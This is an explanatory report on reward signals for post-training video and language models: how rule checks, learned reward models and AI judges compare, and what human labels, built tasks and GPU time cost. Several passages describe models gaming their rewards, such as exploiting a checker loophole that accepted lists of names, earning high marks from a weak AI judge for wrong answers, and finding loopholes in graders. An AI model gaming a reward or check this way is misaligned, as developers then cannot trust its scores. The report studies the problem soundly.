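Fresh labels should help when the generator's outputs are unlike the reward model's training data. Su and colleagues tested this indirectly, using a cheaper substitute for new human labels. Their method, CoRe, updates the reward model ten times for every generator update and trains it to rank preferred real videos above the generator's latest clips. The reward model also learns to rank those real videos above worse real ones, so that it doesn't just learn to recognise real footage.

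Even with an updated reward model, dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90 and then fell below 20 in runs without further safeguards. CoRe therefore stops optimizing a generated clip's score once it reaches that of the matching real clip, and also pulls the generator's features towards those of the real clip. With these additions, dynamic degree was 86.7 after 600 steps.

CoRe's overall gain is less certain. In the main results, the average over six VBench measures rises from 81.4 before training to 84.1. But the appendix lists two runs of the same method at the same step, and their scores average 81.0 and 81.4. Both runs still produced videos with motion, so the method seems to prevent the collapse, even if it doesn't reliably improve the videos overall.

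### Are rule checks harder to exploit?

The word problems allow the most direct comparison, because the same model trained on the same task with each kind of reward. Without a penalty, the larger model reached 72.9% with the rule check and 1.9% with the AI judge. The judge was small, and a stronger one would probably have been harder to exploit, but this one gave high marks to wrong answers even though it had the correct answer.

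Rule checks are harder to exploit only if the developers would accept every output that passes, including outputs the model starts to produce during training. The simple train checker failed this condition from the start, but the problem became visible only halfway through training. If a neural network reads the output before the rule is applied, it also has to stay accurate as the outputs change.

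Rules are easier to repair than learned rewards. Once Helff and colleagues knew that the checker accepted lists of names, one change to it fixed this. Su and colleagues had to update their reward model throughout training because its errors weren't confined to a single loophole.

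## What labels, checks and proxies cost at scale

A program can score an output for almost nothing, but someone has to write and test the program, and fix it when a model exploits a loophole. Human labels need less preparation, but each one adds to the cost. Which is cheaper depends largely on how many outputs need scoring. For video, generating the outputs can cost more than scoring them.

### What one judgement costs

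Published pay for judging videos ranges from about 20 cents to more than a dollar, partly because some tasks take much longer than others. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for long generated videos, had workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site compare pairs of videos. *VADB* (2025), a collection of videos rated for beauty, had annotators score each video from 1 to 10 and write a comment. *PlaylistEval* (2026) asked people to compare two written answers about very long videos, after an AI model had picked out the relevant moments. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions with images, matched annotators to questions in their own academic subject.

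| Source | Task | Pay or time | Cost of one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VADB* | Score a video and comment on it | 1.5 yuan | About $0.21 |
| *SLVMEval* | Compare two videos | $2,685 for 3,793 comparisons | $0.71 |
| *PlaylistEval* | Compare two answers about a long video | 7 to 11 minutes at $8.23 an hour | $0.96 to $1.51 |
| *MRMR* | Annotate a question, then validate it | 14 minutes at $7 an hour | $1.63 |

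The *MRMR* rate was comparable to a teaching assistant's pay at the annotators' universities. Practising doctors or lawyers would presumably cost far more.

A finished label usually costs several times as much as one judgement because several people judge each item. *VADB* had ten people score each video and paid three more 0.5 yuan each to tag it. The total was 16.5 yuan (about $2.30) per video, or roughly $30,000 for all 13,000 videos. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, collected 2,696 votes on 750 pairs, an average of 3.6 per pair, and required people to watch for at least ten seconds before each vote.

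AI labels can be much cheaper than human labels. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) put the cost of a person reviewing one video at $0.40, based on three minutes of work at $8 an hour. One model's run used 1.9 million tokens and cost about $3.70. If it covered all 298 candidate videos, each verdict cost just over a cent. But the project was collecting only relevant videos, and finding one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost almost $1.

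AI judges can also score the same video differently each time. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI judges the same videos twice, with the randomness setting at zero. Between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, depending on the judge. Averaging several verdicts would reduce this variation, but the developer would have to pay for each one.

### An estimate for 30,000 comparisons

Labeling 30,000 pairs of short clips, the number ordinary DPO started from in the DenseDPO experiments, would take one annotator 500 hours at one minute per comparison. At the average wage in *PlaylistEval*, $8.23 an hour, that would cost $4,115. The total rises in proportion to the time per comparison and the number of annotators labeling each pair.

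| Annotators per pair | Minutes per comparison | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | $4,115 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,500 | $12,345 |
| 3 | 3 | 4,500 | $37,035 |
| 10 | 1 | 5,000 | $41,150 |

These figures leave out the cost of recruitment, training and reviewers who settle disagreements. One minute per comparison is plausible for two five-second clips and a single question, but probably too short for several questions. On the same assumptions, VideoReward's 182,000 comparisons, with three annotators each, would cost about $75,000. The real figure was probably higher, because those annotators judged three dimensions and also graded each clip.

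Epipolar-DPO had no labelling costs, but generating its dataset took about 1,980 GPU hours on Nvidia A6000s. Kupyn and colleagues made 162,000 videos, three for each of 54,000 prompts or starting images, using about 44 seconds of GPU time per video. The dataset would cost about $1,980 for each dollar of hourly rent per GPU. Fine-tuning took two days on four of the same GPUs, or 192 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed for the dataset.

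A team using human labels also has to generate videos, so automatic scoring saves only the labelling. It may require more videos, since Kupyn and colleagues needed three per prompt rather than two.

How much the saving matters depends on the generator. At 44 seconds per video, generating the 60,000 clips for 30,000 pairs would take about 730 GPU hours. That would cost about $730 at an assumed rent of $1 per GPU hour, and labels from three annotators would cost 17 times as much.

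With a commercial generator, the videos would cost more than the labels. The dataset-construction paper used Seedance 2.0, which cost $0.15 per second of video, or $0.75 for a five-second clip. At that price, 60,000 clips would cost $45,000. Adding labels from three annotators would bring the total to about $57,000, so free labels would save only about a fifth.

### What a checked task costs to create

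Many developers of language models buy tasks with built-in checks from specialist companies. In a post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain draw on interviews with 18 people from these companies and from AI laboratories. Several interviewees put the price of a task, including its instructions and grader, at $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as a shared licence.

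Some tasks also need an environment, a simulated piece of software for the model to work in. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A laboratory buys each copy once and reuses it for later models. One person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000.

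Much of the work goes into making the checks reliable. One founder told Barber and Denain that protecting a grader against reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Existing software is a cheaper source of tasks, but most of it is unsuitable. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub. It kept a change only if, among other conditions, at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty.

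AI models can now build tasks at a fraction of these prices. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) produced 1,118 simulated app environments with checks written in code for $302.12, or 27 cents each. About 83% passed the system's own verification, and the team kept the rest too. *CrossEnv* (2026) used 206 million tokens on 100 environments, which yielded 51,566 candidate tasks. That is about 4,000 tokens per candidate, not counting those used to write out the tasks and decide which to accept. The figure is low partly because each new environment can be combined with the existing ones.

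A tested check adds considerably to the cost of a task. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), an AI-built task with a tested check cost $4.36 and took 16.1 minutes, while one without a check cost $0.86 and took 5.2 minutes. *OpenForgeRL* used the cheaper tasks only for supervised fine-tuning. In that setting, an AI judge's verdict is often used only once, to filter examples, whereas in reward training a model has many attempts to find and exploit a grading mistake.

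Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that computing costs justify paying for better tasks. It assumes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480 per training run.

A task would use $2,400 of computing power over five runs, so a faulty $200 task could waste far more money than its low price saved. Mechanize sells tasks, and laboratories that run their own models may pay less than $15 per million tokens. Redwood Research put the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied that this estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. If the low end is right, cheap tasks waste little computing power, though a bad check can still teach the model the wrong behaviour.

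Under the same assumptions, an automatic check isn't always cheap per output. With 64 attempts in each of five runs, each task is used to score 320 outputs. A $200 task costs 63 cents per output, and a $2,000 task costs $6.25, more than any of the human judgements in the first table. But the price includes the task itself, and an expert would need much longer than a minute to check complex software.

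Laboratories appear to spend much less on tasks than on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

### One check for thousands of videos

A check costs much less per output when a program can keep generating new examples of the same task. *VBVR-Pro* uses such programs to make visual puzzles. More than 50 researchers and engineers helped build generators for 300 kinds of puzzle, and the team wrote a separate scorer for each of 100 kinds.

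Building the scorers took detailed work. In one puzzle, a black ball must swallow coloured balls in order of size. The scorer finds the balls by their colour and records when each one disappears. It then checks the order, whether the balls touched, how much the black ball grew and whether the remaining balls stayed still. People chose the weight of each check. Little of this could be reused to score a path through a maze.

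Reward training used 50 of the puzzle types, with 1,024 videos in each batch. If each of the 2,200 steps used a new batch, the scorers would have judged about 2.25 million videos, or 45,000 per puzzle type. At one minute per video, a person would need 37,500 hours to do the same work, at a cost of about $309,000 at $8.23 an hour, so even an expensive scorer could cost less at this scale.

Xu and colleagues also compared the scorers with human votes on 100 puzzles. The scorers were both the cheapest and the most accurate evaluators in this case, matching an individual vote just over 60% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5. The highest possible agreement was about 77%, because people disagreed with each other.

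### Where the time goes during training

GRPO must score new outputs at every training step, but a simple check on text adds very little time. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) measured 121.6 seconds per step with random rewards on eight A800 GPUs. Its rule-based reward added 0.7% to that time, while a learned reward model added 8.3%.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* doesn't separately time the check in VideoRLVR, the puzzle-video method described earlier, but its other timings give a rough upper limit. On eight B200 GPUs, a training step took 93.5 seconds when the model was updated on the first 10 denoising steps and 156 seconds when it was updated on all 20, so the extra 10 took 62.5 seconds. If the first 10 took about as long, only 31 seconds of the shorter training step remain for generating the videos, checking them and everything else, so the check takes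 at most about a third of the time. It probably takes much less, since the paper calls video generation a significant bottleneck.

An AI judge that reasons at length changes this balance. In *StageBreaker*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO-style training with two such judges, which examine many frames and write out their reasoning before giving a score. Judging and updating the generator together took 63% to 75% of the time in each training step. Generation was unusually fast because the generators needed only a few denoising steps for each part of a video.

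Running the judge on separate GPUs made training 20% to 29% slower in tests by Peng and colleagues, even though the judge could score finished videos while the generator made more. The generator's GPUs had to wait for the last scores, and the judge's GPUs were then idle while the generator was updated. In one case, the judge's GPUs were idle for 64% of the step.

*StageBreaker* avoids much of this waiting by starting the update before the scores arrive. In GRPO, the gradient from each video is its advantage multiplied by a quantity that doesn't depend on the reward. The system computes this quantity while the judge scores the videos, then multiplies it by the advantage. It also avoids a repeated calculation and moves some work to idle GPUs. These changes made training up to 1.41 times as fast as running the stages one after another.

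*VBVR-Pro* directly compares rule-based scorers with a VLM judge. On 128 H800 GPUs, 2,200 training steps took 5.1 days with the scorers and 8.3 days with the judge. The scorers ran on ordinary processors while the GPUs generated more videos, whereas the judge needed half of the GPU memory. Using the judge took about 9,800 more GPU hours, which would add about $9,800 to the cost of the run for every dollar of hourly rent per GPU. The team would save this amount on every training run of the same length but has to write the scorers only once.

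### What makes each cost grow

Human labels have fixed costs too. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a fast video generator, had five professional annotators rate 200 pairs and discuss their disagreements before the main annotation. It also measured annotator agreement on 1,000 pairs during the main annotation. These costs are small when spread over its 64,390 pairs, but they would add much more to the cost per pair in a set of 500.

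| Change | Human labels | Checks and measured proxies | Generation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of content | New instructions and another trial round | Often a new program or formula | Little change if the clips are similar |
| Longer videos | More viewing time per label | Little for a simple check, more for an AI judge | More computing power per video |
| Better generators | New labels, and more annotators for close pairs | Harder tasks and repairs to loopholes | Depends on the new generator's size and speed |

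Rule checks take the most work to extend to new kinds of content. The same people can compare two clips of a dancer or two clips of a storm, but a maze checker can't judge either. The work varies more for measured proxies. Epipolar-DPO's score works for many static scenes and uses existing algorithms, while NewtonRewards needed 50,000 simulated training clips for just five kinds of motion.

Longer videos most directly raise the cost of each human label, because someone has to watch them. A simple checking program may have to read more frames, but this takes little compute compared with generating them. Training also slows down, because the usual methods update the generator by rerunning it over the whole video.

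Human labels become outdated as generators improve, as VideoReward's did. A rule for solving a maze doesn't become outdated in the same way, but the mazes can become too easy. One person told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might drop a task once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, and then it has to make or buy harder ones. A more capable model may also find loopholes that earlier models missed.

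### Using human labels last

*TeleBoost* divides the post-training of a video generator into three stages. Supervised fine-tuning first trains it to follow instructions and avoid severe failures. GRPO then improves what automatic evaluators can score, such as picture quality and consistency over time. Finally, DPO uses human preferences to improve overall qualities that are hard to express as a reward.

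This order also reduces the need for human labelling. GRPO needs a score for every new video, which would be very expensive to get from annotators, while DPO can reuse a limited set of labelled pairs. *TeleBoost* instead justifies the order on the grounds that pursuing every goal at once often makes training unstable or leads the generator to exploit its rewards. Early work on stability also makes the later scores more informative. The middle stage may still depend on human labels indirectly, because some automatic evaluators were trained on people's preferences.

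DeepSeek-R1 also learned from preference rewards only near the end of its training. Other developers bring in human preferences earlier. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, published in April 2026, uses GRPO with rewards based on human feedback right after supervised fine-tuning. Its remaining stages add a language model that rewrites users' prompts, and they make the finished generator more efficient to run.
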